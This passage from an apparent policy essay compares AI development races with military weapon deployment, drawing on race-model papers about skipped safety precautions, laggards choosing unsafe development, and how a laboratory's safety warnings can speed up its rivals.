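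The model also ends when somebody deploys, but armies introduce weapons in many small steps and can change course after an accident. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a race with many rounds, in which teams can follow or skip safety precautions. The chance of disaster rises with the number of times the winner skipped them. In such a race, an early accident could still make later rounds safer.

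In the simplified AI race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If governments behave similarly, a pause after an accident could last as long as each side saw the other keeping to it, but the side that was behind would be more tempted to break it.

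An accident can also speed up a rival by revealing what a weapon can do. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish evidence of a dangerous capability. The warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. Suppose protection cuts the chance of an accident by five percentage points, while a faster rival adds eight. If the rival speeds up half the time, the warning adds four points on average and removes five, so the risk falls by one point.

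Ding finds that a laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk if its only reason to publish them is to prevent a shared accident, because it would stay silent if a warning would raise the risk. Outside rewards for publishing can remove this guarantee. A battlefield accident also lacks the guarantee, because nobody weighed the benefits of a warning before the weapon failed. A government that publicises an enemy's accident to win support has something to gain even if the news leads other armies to buy the same weapon.
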